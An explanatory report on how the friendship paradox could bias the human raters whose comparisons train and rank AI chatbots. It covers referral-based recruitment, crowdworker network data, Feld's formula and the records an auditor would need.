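# Friendship-paradox bias in human feedback for AI alignment

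## Human feedback, raters and the friendship paradox

The friendship paradox is a regularity of social networks in which people reached through someone else's ties have, on average, more ties than people picked at random. Recruiting by word of mouth therefore overrepresents well-connected people. As part of alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people want, developers recruit large numbers of people, known as raters, to compare a chatbot's answers. Their judgments help to train the chatbot or to rank it against rivals. If the raters joined through friends and colleagues, the finished system could lean towards what well-connected people like. Very little research has tested whether this happens.

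### How raters' choices become scores

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a rater preferred. In a typical session the rater talks with a model, sees two candidate replies and marks the better one, often on a graded scale. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on training chatbots, describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work on Anthropic's assistant Claude, that forces a choice. Before training, developers usually discard the grades and keep only which answer won. They ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

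Many raters work for data companies, which sell their judgements to developers. A small contract costs around $500,000 by Lambert's account and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries and detailed written instructions. Developers also collect feedback from the public. ChatGPT has shown some users two answers side by side to compare, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

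The standard way to train on such records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a study of how people's preferences about AI differ, describes the process. Developers collect pairwise comparisons and use them to train a second model, called the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a single number. That number is then the signal for reinforcement learning, which shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well.

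Choices and numbers meet in a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score leaves these chances the same.

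Training applies the formula in reverse, starting from the raters' choices and adjusting the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Suppose 100 raters compare the same two answers and 60 prefer A. The best-fitting gap in scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If 80 had preferred A, it would be 1.39. The gap depends on the share of these particular raters who preferred A, and the formula has no term for who they were or how they came to take part. Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly on the comparisons, but those comparisons still come from raters.

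Public leaderboards use the same kind of comparison to score whole models instead of single answers. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two models and votes for one or declares a tie. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field, compares countries by the Arena scores of their best models, which in 2026 were 1,503 for the United States and 1,464 for China. Arena's scale follows chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds. A 39-point lead therefore means winning about 56 of every 100 votes, not counting ties, and would disappear if six of those votes went the other way. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from the same course, reports that Arena's revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026, about eight months after it began selling comparison tests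 to companies.

Researchers already know many ways comparisons go wrong. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site that collects votes on chatbot answers and releases them openly, lists several. People favor a certain style of answer, give too much weight to an answer's opening words, and trust replies more when they arrive quickly. These faults in how people judge would remain even in a perfect random sample, whereas the friendship paradox concerns who does the judging.

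### What people still judge in 2026

People now supply only part of the feedback. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass a test, developers can reward the model for correct answers without a rater. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out that many realistic language tasks have no reliable checker, and describe a growing reliance on human feedback for these tasks. Lambert's examples of such tasks are judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

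AI models have taken over some of this work too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes a move beyond human-annotated data towards feedback generated by AI models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges answers against written principles. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training", the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Sharma and McCain were in a position to know, since they wrote the paper as Anthropic researchers.

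In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference data among the training material and adds that it may train on chats when users send feedback with the thumbs buttons.

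Outsiders do not know how large the human share is; Lambert calls the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models unknown. That share limits how much bias the friendship paradox can introduce, because who recruited whom can matter only for the part of training, or of a leaderboard, that depends on people's choices. It makes no difference to a program that checks a proof. The effect on AI judges is less clear, since a judge that learned from human comparisons could have picked up any skew in them.

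Outsiders learn even less about how human feedback is produced. Anthropic's system card has one short paragraph on crowd workers, which covers fair pay and safe working conditions but not how the platforms find them. The EU's AI Act requires summaries of training content, but the one for Claude Opus 5 does not describe the raters. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, grades these summaries. It gave the summary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The grades cover all training content, so they are only a rough guide to openness about raters.

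In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Their criteria cover the sources of new human-made data and the instructions given to workers. The criteria and the list of companies both changed between editions, which may explain part of the fall, but most companies that appeared in both lost points. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly released model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* gives "whose human feedback?" as the first problem with RLHF.

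### The paradox in a group of five

The target population is the people whose preferences the data should represent, such as all adults in France who use a chatbot. The sample is the people who actually rated answers. A sample can be skewed only relative to a target population, so no one can measure the skew if the developer never names one.

A network consists of people and the ties between pairs of them, and a person's degree is the number of ties they have. The same person can have different degrees in different networks. Someone may have hundreds of contacts on a forum for freelancers and three friends in town. If a recruiter's invitations travel through the forum, only the forum ties count.

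The paradox goes back to the sociologist Scott Feld, who explained it in *Why Your Friends Have More Friends Than You Do* (1991). A person with 40 friends appears in 40 other people's circles, while a person with one friend appears in one, so anybody who works through those circles will come across the popular person 40 times as often. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, trace the paradox's name to Ezra Zuckerman and John Jost in 1999.

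A star of five people is enough to show the effect. The person at the centre has a tie to each of the other four, who have no ties to one another. The centre has degree 4 and everyone else has degree 1, so the mean degree is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1.6. Now suppose a recruiter reaches people by picking one of the four ties at random, then one of its two ends at random. The centre is at four of the eight ends and each of the others is at one, so the mean degree of the person reached is (4 × 4 + 4 × 1)/8 = 2.5. The centre is a fifth of the group but accounts for half of the people the recruiter would reach.

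If the same five people were connected in a ring, each to two neighbours, both averages would be 2 and there would be no paradox. The paradox occurs only when people have different numbers of friends, and Feld's general formula shows that it grows stronger as those numbers vary more. Real friendship networks fall between the ring and the star. Feld took an example from *The Adolescent Society*, James Coleman's study of American high schools. Girls at one school, "Marketville", had 2.7 friends on average, while their friends had an average of 3.4.

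People often state the paradox as "most people have fewer friends than their friends do". That was true at Marketville, where 80 of 146 girls had fewer friends than their own friends had on average, and 41 had more. But it need not be true of every network. Feld drew a contrived network of six people in which four have more friends than their friends have on average. The comparison of averages is the one that matters for recruitment, and it holds in every network where some people have more friends than others.

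### What it takes to skew an AI system

Oversampling well-connected raters distorts the measured preferences only if those raters' preferences differ from other people's. Suppose the five people in the star compare two answers, and the centre prefers A while the other four prefer B. Support for A in the group is 20%, but a developer who reached raters only by following ties would measure it at about 50%. A reward model fitted to those votes would score the two answers equally, while one fitted to votes from the whole group would score B 1.39 points higher. If the centre also preferred B, the developer would still sample the centre too often, but the result would be the same as in a fair sample.

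The friendship paradox can skew an AI system only if raters are recruited through social ties, well-connected people prefer different answers from everyone else, and no later step corrects the difference.

Recruitment through ties includes referral bonuses, word of mouth and invitations forwarded in group chats. A developer who draws names at random from a full list of users avoids friendship-paradox bias, even if all of those users know each other. Samples can also be lopsided for other reasons. Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human preferences, warns that high-volume annotators dominate the training data of language models. Someone who rates 5,000 pairs will outweigh someone who rates 50 however the two were recruited, and this imbalance calls for a different remedy.

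Arithmetic guarantees the friendship paradox for degree, the number of ties a person has. According to Lee and Jo, the paradox extends to another trait when that trait correlates with degree. Measurement is needed to tell whether well-connected people differ from others in what they want from a chatbot, such as short answers or a blunt tone.

An organiser can correct the skew deliberately by giving less weight to feedback from over-represented people, which is roughly what *Graph-Preference Learning*, a 2026 conference paper on this problem, proposes. Quotas by age or language might remove some of it, even if nobody chose them with social ties in mind, and later training on checkable tasks might dilute it. Later steps can also make the skew worse. In the Stanford chapter's worked example, which uses illustrative figures rather than measurements, a 10% sampling bias grows into a 40% performance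 gap after one cycle, because users whom the system serves badly stop taking part and supply even less data.

The next sections test each link, starting with recruitment because a dataset whose raters all joined independently of one another needs no further check for this bias.

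## Finding out whether raters were reached through social ties

Researchers usually say where their raters came from, but only in broad terms. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers covered 2,667 tasks in which people labelled or judged text, and 90.4% of the tasks came with some recruitment information. Researchers who used people to evaluate models gave less than those who were building datasets. The information is typically a category, such as crowdworkers, experts or the authors themselves. A crowdworker could have found the task on a public list or heard about it from a friend, so the category doesn't show whether a social tie was involved.

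Raters come mainly through paid referral, word of mouth, volunteer projects, survey panels, public comparison sites and feedback buttons. These channels differ in whether they recruit through social ties, what makes some people more likely than others to take part, and what screening follows.

### Paid referrals

Mercor hires professionals such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to help train AI models for leading labs, and it pays people to refer others. Anyone except its own full-time employees can make referrals. When somebody signs up through a referrer's personal link and starts paid work, the referrer receives 20% of that person's earnings up to a cap. For hourly contracts, the cap is four times the hourly rate, according to Mercor's *Referral Policy and FAQs*. A recruit on $100 an hour would therefore earn the referrer $400 after 20 hours of work.

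Mercor's page *Know great people?* advertises rewards of $250 to $15,000 per referral. Ordinary hourly work cannot explain the top figure. The cap for hourly work is four times the hourly rate, so a $15,000 reward would require pay of $3,750 an hour. Mercor gives its average pay as $106 an hour, which would cap the reward at $424. The largest rewards presumably come from contracts paid by task, which have their own caps.

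On the same page, Mercor claims that referrals are "10× more likely to get hired", but it does not say compared with whom or how it worked this out. Referrers may choose good candidates, or the other applicants may include many who apply to everything. But if the claim holds for applicants in general, a small share of referred applicants could supply much of the workforce. If one applicant in ten were referred, referred people would make up 53% of those hired.

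An older Mercor job listing, *Expert Model Trainer*, offered up to $560 for each successful referral, with "no limit on how many people you can refer". At one stage, Mercor limited referrals to 100 a day. Under the current policy, a referrer can receive credit for up to 100 new people in any 30 days and hold up to 5,000 active referrals at once, so one person can still sign up about 1,200 people a year.

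Most of these referrals probably follow a real tie. Mercor suggests sharing the link with friends and colleagues, and lets users upload their LinkedIn contacts, which it matches with open jobs. If a user asks for an introduction, Mercor invites the contact on the user's behalf. Someone with 2,000 LinkedIn contacts can appear in far more of these uploads than someone with 20, as in the friendship paradox. Mercor's *Refer someone* also describes a faster route, which lets selected experts recommend up to three people a week whom they know personally.

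Some referrals do not follow a social tie, however, because Mercor lets referrers advertise jobs publicly, and a link can bring in strangers. A recruit who does not recognise the referrer can dispute the connection, and the referrer then has five business days to produce evidence of two-way contact. Mercor's records are therefore good but not conclusive evidence of a social tie.

Referrers also do not choose contacts at random. They earn money only if Mercor hires the person they refer, and Mercor advises them to look for people such as PhDs, lawyers and senior engineers. Someone who knows dozens of referrers, such as a popular electrician, may therefore never receive a link. Candidates who do receive one then apply and have an interview with an AI. Mercor says that it judges everyone on their own qualifications, but also that candidates a referrer has vouched for are three times more likely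 to be hired. Both statements could be true if referrers vouch only for strong candidates.

Several other firms that hire people for AI work have similar schemes:

- Handshake pays 10% of the recruit's hourly rate for each hour worked, up to 40 times that amount. This comes to four times the hourly rate, the same as Mercor's cap, but the bonus also stops after six months. Only active contractors can refer others.
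- Alignerr pays once when the recruit finishes onboarding and again after 10 hours of labelling. The amounts vary by country.
- Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, gives contributors personal links and suggests colleagues and former classmates as candidates. It says that it screens all applicants equally.
- CrowdGen's *Refer your friends and earn $20 per referral* advertised unlimited referrals for a project evaluating social media videos, with priority for people aged 50 and over. The job may not have involved preference data.

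These schemes show that companies are willing to pay to find raters through social ties, but none of the five appears to publish the share of its raters who came by referral. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which Scale AI funded, surveyed a random selection of Outlier's US workers by email and analysed 914 replies. It describes the workers' age, education, other jobs, weekly hours and motives, but not how they heard about Outlier, which would have shown what share came by referral.

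Small research projects can recruit raters through personal contacts without any formal scheme. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal Signals* (2026) used freelance platforms and "trusted professional contacts" to recruit eight people to label Russian social media posts. The data were labels rather than preferences, but a team collecting preferences could easily recruit in the same way, and who could take part would then depend on whom the team knew.

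### Word of mouth among crowdworkers

Amazon Mechanical Turk is a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Its workers talk to one another, even though the site seems to recruit them without social ties, since any eligible worker can accept a posted task. In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray and colleagues (2016) set out to map who talked to whom. They ran the study in August and September 2015, when workers were doing all sorts of small tasks, so it is evidence about an earlier crowd, not today's AI raters.

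The researchers paid each worker $1 for about ten minutes' work. Workers first chose a nickname and answered questions about their background and experience. They then swapped nicknames with other workers they knew, in person, by phone or however they liked. Finally, they saw a map of the network and could add a tie to anyone whose nickname they had. False ties were unlikely, since a worker would normally need to be in touch with someone to learn their nickname. The researchers also didn't pay per tie, because doing so would have encouraged people to add contacts they hardly knew. The map misses ties between workers who never swapped nicknames, so the true network was probably denser.

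The task was completed by 10,354 workers, which the researchers considered roughly a census of those active at the time. Only 1,389 of them (13.4%) had a tie to another worker. Those 1,389 had 7.6 ties on average, but the median was 2 and the maximum was 321. A recruiter who followed only these ties could never have reached the other 8,965 workers. This is a worse problem than oversampling popular people, because weighting can't recover the opinions of people who had no chance of taking part.

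About 90% of the ties were between workers who talked on forums, and 83.0% of connected workers used at least one forum, compared with 55.5% of the rest. Unlike a personal invitation, a forum post about a well-paid task is visible to anyone who reads the forum, so seeing it depends on reading the forum rather than on how many friends a person has there. Reading several forums gives a person more chances to hear about a task, and 32.4% of connected workers used more than one.

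Personal word of mouth was more common outside the United States. Among connected pairs of international workers, 76.7% used one-to-one channels such as messaging or meeting in person. In the United States, 91.1% of connected pairs talked on forums. The same public task could therefore spread through forums in one country and through friendships in another.

Connected workers also differed from the others in experience and standing:

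| | Connected workers | Other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Active for more than a year | 54.9% | 45.9% |
| Had Amazon's "Master" status | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| Average share of work approved | 98.6% | 97.4% |

Workers with ties also found the task sooner. Yin and colleagues grouped workers by order of arrival, 200 at a time, and the share with ties fell over time. Among connected workers, those who came early also tended to have more ties. The researchers had announced the first two small batches on a forum, so they left those days out of the group comparison. They also kept the map open after the task closed to give late arrivals time to add their contacts.

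If other tasks follow the same pattern, a client who closes a task once the first few hundred places fill will get more connected workers than one who leaves it open for two weeks, even without a referral scheme. But the evidence comes from one task, which was about workers' contacts and may have appealed more to people who had some.

Quality filters could add to the effect by favouring people with more ties, even if the filters have nothing to do with friendship. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers describe their alignment work, covers Anthropic's early research on human feedback, published in 2022. Anthropic, presumably seeking reliable work, mainly hired US workers with Master status from Mechanical Turk and selected "those who were most prolific". In the 2015 data, about 20% of Masters had ties to other workers, compared with 13.4% of the whole crowd. If that pattern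 lasted until 2022, choosing only Masters would have raised the share of connected workers by about half.

### Volunteers, panels and public sites

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project, started by the German non-profit LAION in 2022, to collect conversations and ratings for training a chatbot. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that over 13,000 volunteers took part, working in 35 languages. The organisers announced a questionnaire on the project's channel on Discord, a chat platform, and 270 people answered. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), the organisers warn that recruiting respondents this way is "biased towards users who are present on the platform". They also expected active contributors to be more likely to reply. The answers therefore cannot show who the other volunteers were or how they found the project.

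*The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes Aya, another large volunteer effort, as having 3,000 contributors from 119 countries. About two-thirds were men, most were aged 18 to 25, and a small number of contributors did most of the work. They mainly produced examples of instructions and answers, not comparisons. The paper does not say how contributors heard about Aya. Volunteer projects can spread through friends, a news story or a post by someone famous, so an auditor has to ask how contributors found the project. The answer is hard to guess because an open project may have no recruiter and no list of people who could have joined.

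For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork platform Prolific and paid them £9 an hour to fill in a survey and rate replies from 21 models. They matched the United Kingdom and United States samples to the census, but do not claim that these fully represent either country, because the samples are small and come from a restricted pool of online workers. Meta's Community Alignment dataset drew about 15,000 participants from five countries through the polling company YouGov, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

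Researchers who use a panel choose from people who have already signed up, so they do not follow social ties themselves. Whether raters were reached through ties depends on how they joined the panel. If many signed up because a friend recommended it, well-connected people could be too common in the pool, and a random draw from the pool would keep that imbalance.

Quotas may not remove the bias either. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, a comparison of Prolific with the polling company Ipsos, lists the quotas for Prolific's representative samples as age, sex, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. A sample could match the population on all four and still contain too many people with large social circles. There is no direct evidence that this happened in PRISM or Community Alignment. But these two are the easiest of the named datasets to check, because the panel companies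 have a record of every member they could ask.

Public comparison sites such as Arena don't recruit raters. Visitors come and vote when they choose. Some may have followed a link from a friend, but others may have read about the site or searched for a free chatbot. Kirk and colleagues (2024) note that the published Chatbot Arena data had no information about users and leaned heavily towards coding and software. They attribute the choice of topics to the host, Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. So an audience can be unusual without any evidence of the friendship paradox.

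Votes from feedback buttons depend on who uses a product, who sees the button and who chooses to click it. The company does not reach these people through social ties, and it can screen their votes only afterwards, by deciding which to keep. The product may have spread by word of mouth, but that matters only if the company treats the votes as the views of a wider public. If the target population is the product's own users, those who joined because of friends belong in it as much as anyone else.

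### Being known, recruiting others and rating a lot

A well-connected person can gain influence over preference data in several ways, and only one of them is the friendship paradox.

The friendship paradox applies when raters refer people they know. A translator who knows 40 current raters is much more likely to receive a referral link than one who knows a single rater, because any of the 40 could send her one.

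After joining, she might refer people herself. If she brings in 30 of a project's 100 raters, and most of her friends are translators from the same city, translators from that city will strongly influence the results. The cause is homophily, the tendency of similar people to know each other, combined with one very successful recruiter. This could happen even if everybody had the same number of friends, as long as some people recruited harder than others. Yin and colleagues found homophily among crowdworkers by country, length of experience and type of task, but no strong, consistent evidence of it by age, gender or education.

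She might also rate far more answers than other people. In the Oxford Economics survey, 14% of Outlier workers spent under five hours a week on the platform and 9% spent 40 or more, at least eight times as long. Feedback buttons create the same imbalance, since a person who opens a chatbot every day has about 30 times as many chances to click as one who opens it once a month. Anthropic's selection of the "most prolific" workers in 2022 also favoured people who did a lot of work, whether or not anybody knew them.

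These effects are easy to confuse because the same person can receive many invitations, send many and submit many ratings. Social ties usually run both ways, so someone whom many people could invite can also invite many people, and well-connected people are often more active too. But the problems need different remedies. A limit on ratings per person restrains heavy users and a limit on invitations restrains busy recruiters, but neither changes the translator's better odds of being invited.

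### Records an auditor should request

An auditor needs records for individual raters, with names replaced by codes. A vendor's statement that it "uses several channels" is not enough, because the share of raters who came by referral could still be 5% or 80%.

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Definition of the target population, with any quotas | Whom the raters should represent |
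| How each rater first heard of the platform, and how they joined this project | Whether a social tie led them there at either stage |
| The code of the person who referred each rater, with the date | How long the referral chains are and whether a few people recruited many raters |
| Numbers who applied, passed screening and started work, by channel | Whether screening raises or lowers the share of referred people |
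| When and where the organiser advertised the task, and when each rater joined | Whether forum members filled the early places |
| Number of ratings by each person | Whether a few heavy raters dominate |
| How many people each rater knew who could have invited them | The rater's degree in the network that mattered |

Some companies already have much of this. Under Mercor's *Expert Referral Program Terms and Conditions*, each referrer has a unique code, and the system automatically links recruits to it. Mercor also tracks referred candidates from sign-up to payment. With the same data for other applicants, an auditor could test the claim that referrals are ten times more likely to be hired. A project can also release individual records without names. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues published a coded identity and a detailed profile for every participant. An AI developer that buys ratings from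 another company may have none of these records, so it should ask for them before signing the contract.

A rater with no recorded referrer may still have been recruited through a social tie. Mercor does not credit a referral if the recruit claims the link too late, generally more than seven days after creating an account, or if the referrer has already reached the 30-day limit. Friends can also mention a job without sending a link. Once strangers who clicked on a public advertisement are excluded, the referral log therefore gives a minimum for the number of raters recruited through social ties.

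The log also doesn't record how many people could have invited a rater. Mercor credits only the first referrer, so a rater who got links from five friends looks the same as one who got a single link. Uploaded LinkedIn contacts would not solve this, because most of them may never refer anyone and many users will not upload their contacts.

The simplest method is to ask raters who or what first told them about the work, and how many people they knew at that time who were already doing it. The second question specifies the time because friends made later could not have recruited them. On platforms like Mercor, where outsiders can also refer people, it should include acquaintances who were sharing referral links without doing the work. If the company has no useful records, an auditor can ask a random sample of current raters. With 200 replies and few refusals, the estimated share who came through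 someone they knew should be within about seven percentage points of the true figure.

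## Calculating how far connected people are over-represented

If an auditor finds that 30% of a project's raters joined through someone they knew, the auditor can work out with a short calculation how far this has shifted the sample towards well-connected people. The auditor also needs to know how much people differ in their number of ties, because the size of the shift depends mainly on that.

### From a random tie to Feld's formula

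In the star of five people, the recruiter picked a tie at random and then one of its two ends. In any network, the chance that this method picks a particular person is their number of ties (their degree) divided by the total number of ends, so someone with 30 ties is six times as likely to be picked as someone with 5. This is called degree-proportional sampling, and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Power-law Degree Distributions via Friendship Paradox based Sampling* (Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy, 2019) states the friendship paradox in this form.

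Feld worked out how large the effect is. To average the degrees of the people reached, count each person once for every end they occupy. A person with 30 ties enters the average 30 times, each time with the value 30, and so adds 30 × 30 = 900 to the total. Over the whole network,

mean degree of people reached = (sum of squared degrees)/(sum of degrees)

Dividing top and bottom by the number of people gives the mean squared degree over the mean degree. The variance, a standard measure of spread, is the mean squared degree minus the square of the mean. The mean squared degree is therefore the square of the mean plus the variance, and dividing that by the mean leaves

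mean degree of people reached = mean + variance/mean

The star's variance is 1.44, so the formula gives 1.6 + 1.44/1.6 = 2.5, the same answer as counting the ends one by one.

Suppose that among 1,000 potential raters, 800 have 5 ties each and 200 have 30. The less connected people account for 4,000 tie ends and the connected people for 6,000, which makes 10,000 ends and a mean degree of 10. Connected people are 20% of the population but have 60% of the ends, so they make up 60% of the people whom a recruiter reaches along random ties. The mean degree of the people reached is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20. Feld's formula gives the same result, since the variance is 0.8 × 5² + 0.2 × 20² = 100, and 10 + 100/10 = 20.

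Each connected person is three times as likely to be reached as in a fair draw, because their 30 ties are three times the mean, and each less connected person is half as likely. Any group's share of the people reached is its share of the population multiplied by its mean degree and divided by the overall mean degree. If the connected fifth had only twice as many ties each as everyone else, they would make up 33% of the people reached, and with ten times as many they would make up 71%.

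A small difference between two groups' average number of connections shifts their shares only slightly. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (Ugander, Karrer and colleagues, 2011) analysed the 721 million people who used Facebook in a four-week period in 2011 and had at least one friend there. Women had 198 friends on average and men had 172. Women were about 48% of these users, but one of the two friends in a random friendship, picked at random, was a woman 51.6% of the time.

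The 60% in the example applies only to raters who came through ties. If 30% of a project's raters did so and the other 70% are a fair sample of the 1,000, connected people make up 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32% of all raters. With 5% of raters coming through ties, the figure would be 22%, and with 80% it would be 52%.

### A random tie and a random person's friend

Organisers seldom have a list of every tie. They are more likely to pick some people and ask each to bring a friend. Even if both the people and their friends are picked at random, this differs from picking ties at random because some ties are more likely to be chosen than others. A person with 5 friends names each of them with a probability of one in five, while a person with 30 friends names each with a probability of one in thirty. The result therefore depends on who knows whom.

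If the ties in the example formed at random, 60% of anyone's friends would be connected people, because connected people are at 60% of the ends of ties. Both procedures would then reach connected people 60% of the time, no matter whom the organiser asked.

The bias disappears if connected and less connected people each know only people in their own group. A randomly chosen person is connected 20% of the time and can only name a friend from the same group, so the friend is also connected 20% of the time. A recruiter who picked ties at random would still over-represent connected people, because 3,000 of the 5,000 ties are between them.

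The opposite arrangement makes the bias worse. Suppose each less connected person has five friends, all of them connected. These friendships account for 20 of each connected person's 30 ties, and the other 10 are with connected people. The 800 less connected people always name a connected friend, and the 200 connected people do so a third of the time. Overall, people name a connected friend 87% of the time. The table gives the share of connected people among those reached.

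| Who knows whom | Ties between the groups | Random end of a random tie | Random friend of a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group knows only itself | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| Ties form at random | About 2,400 | 60% | 60% |
| Less connected people know only connected people | 4,000 | 60% | 87% |

Feld made the same point with an example of 16 people, four of whom have three friends each while the other 12 have one. They have 1.5 friends on average. If we pick a random tie and then one of the two people it connects at random, that person has 2.0 friends on average, however the ties are arranged. If we instead pick a random person and then one of their friends at random, that friend has an average of 1.5, 2.0, 2.17 or 2.5 friends in the four arrangements Feld drew.

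That average can equal the population mean but never fall below it. If a person with 30 friends is tied to a person with 5, the person with 5 names the other one time in five, which adds 30/5 = 6 to the total. The other direction adds 5/30, or about 0.17, so the tie contributes about 6.17 in all. A tie between people with equally many friends contributes exactly 2, which is the minimum. If every tie contributed 2, the total divided by the number of people would equal the population mean, so every tie between people with different numbers of friends pushes the average above it.

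Researchers use the name "friendship paradox" for two comparisons, which makes published figures easy to misread. *The enmity paradox* (Ghasemian and Christakis, 2023) calls the comparison based on random ties "global" and the one based on each person's own friends "local".

Real networks usually fall somewhere between random ties and complete separation. On Facebook, people with many friends tended to be friends with each other, but only moderately. The correlation between two friends' numbers of friends was 0.226, where 0 would mean no pattern and 1 a perfect match. If friendships had formed at random, everyone's friends would have had 635 friends on average. Instead, the average was about 300 for the friends of people with very few friends, about 400 for the friends of people with 100 (close to the median of 99), and nearly 820 for the friends of people with a thousand. A random friend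 of a random user was therefore less connected, on average, than someone at the end of a random tie, but still much better connected than the average user, who had 190 friends.

Marketville shows a similar gap between real friends and a random selection. There, 80 girls (55%) had fewer friends than their own friends had on average. Feld calculated that the figure would have been 74% if each girl's friends had been a representative sample of all friends.

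Which calculation fits better depends on the design of the referral scheme. If every member sends a link to everyone they know, and the company hires a fixed share of those who reply, each tie has the same chance of producing a rater and the random-tie figure applies. If each member may invite only one person, the random-friend figure is closer. Mercor's limit of 100 credited recruits in 30 days is so high that most members could invite everyone suitable they know. Both calculations cover only a single round of invitations. Later rounds need a separate calculation because the recruits who send those invitations are no longer a random group.

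### How large the effect is in real networks

Ugander and colleagues found the 190 and 635 by counting every friendship on the site. For Twitter, Lee and Jo cite a study of 28.5 million users by Ben Sliman and Kohli, in which random users had about 42 followers on average, while the accounts they followed had about 1,600. Ghasemian and Christakis studied 24,678 people in 176 villages in rural Honduras. These people had 6.89 friends on average, and their friends had 8.40.

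| Network | Mean for a random person | Mean for people reached through ties | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduran villages, friends | 6.89 | 8.40 | 1.2 |
| Girls at Marketville, friends | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| The 1,000-person example, ties | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Facebook in 2011, friends | 190 | 635 | 3.3 |
| Twitter, followers | 42 | 1,600 | 38 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The Marketville and Facebook figures come from random ties, and the Twitter figure comes from accounts followed by random users. Lee and Jo note that it is unclear which average the Honduran study used. But the differences between the networks are too large for the type of average to be the main explanation.

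Dividing Feld's formula by the mean shows what drives them:

ratio = 1 + (standard deviation/mean)²

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. It was about half the mean at Marketville, equals the mean in the 1,000-person example, and was about one and a half times the mean on Facebook. Over-representation depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which would not change if everybody had ten times as many friends.

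Villages and schools limit that spread. No girl at Marketville had more than seven friends, but Feld counted a friendship only if both girls named each other, so a popular girl's total leaves out anyone who named her but whom she did not name. *The Structure of Negative Social Ties in Rural Village Networks*, a study of the same Honduran villages, reports that people named 4.3 friends on average and that 86.7% named between one and seven. The villages had 140 participants on average, and the researchers counted only ties within a village, so nobody could have thousands of friends. The average of 6.89 is higher than 4.3, presumably because it counts a tie if either person named the other.

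Facebook limited people to 5,000 friends, but a Twitter account can have millions of followers, because following takes one click and usually doesn't need the other person's approval. A few celebrities can therefore raise the average greatly, so the figure of 1,600 is a poor guide to a typical account.

Celebrities do not explain the whole effect. Ugander and colleagues found that 83.6% of Facebook users had fewer friends than the median among their friends, a measure that a few very popular friends can barely change. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (Lerman, 2024) calls this stricter version the strong friendship paradox and reports that it holds for 70% to 90% of members in a variety of networks. For most people, a friend chosen at random to join a project would probably be better connected than they are.

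### Which network carries the invitations

None of the ratios in the table applies directly to AI raters, because only contacts who could pass on an invitation count towards a person's degree. If a doctor has 900 LinkedIn contacts, of whom 12 do AI work or share referral links, the doctor's degree for a referral scheme is closer to 12 than to 900. A colleague with 150 contacts could have a higher degree if 20 of them were already raters.

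The nearest evidence comes from the 2015 map of Amazon Mechanical Turk. The 1,389 workers who had ties had a mean of 7.6, a median of 2 and a maximum of 321. These figures set a minimum for the effect. The spread is smallest if half of these workers had 2 ties each, one had 321 and the rest had about 13. Feld's formula then gives a mean of about 20 ties for people reached along a random tie, and any other distribution with the same three figures would give more. The ratio of this mean to the workers' overall mean was therefore at least 2.7, above the 2.0 in the 1,000-person example and well above the ratios for schools and villages.

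This calculation still leaves out the other 8,965 workers, who had no ties. If the target population is everyone on the platform, the population mean should include them, which lowers it from 7.6 to about 1. The mean for people reached through ties stays at 20 or more, so the ratio rises to at least 20. The Facebook and Marketville figures also exclude people without friends, so they understate the bias for any population that includes them.

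The Mechanical Turk figure is only a rough guide, because the data are eleven years old and most of the connections were through forums, where a contact would not necessarily send a personal invitation. A company with a referral scheme could get a better estimate by asking its raters how many people could have invited them, correcting for the skew already present in a sample of referred raters, and then applying the formula.

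### Close friends and distant contacts

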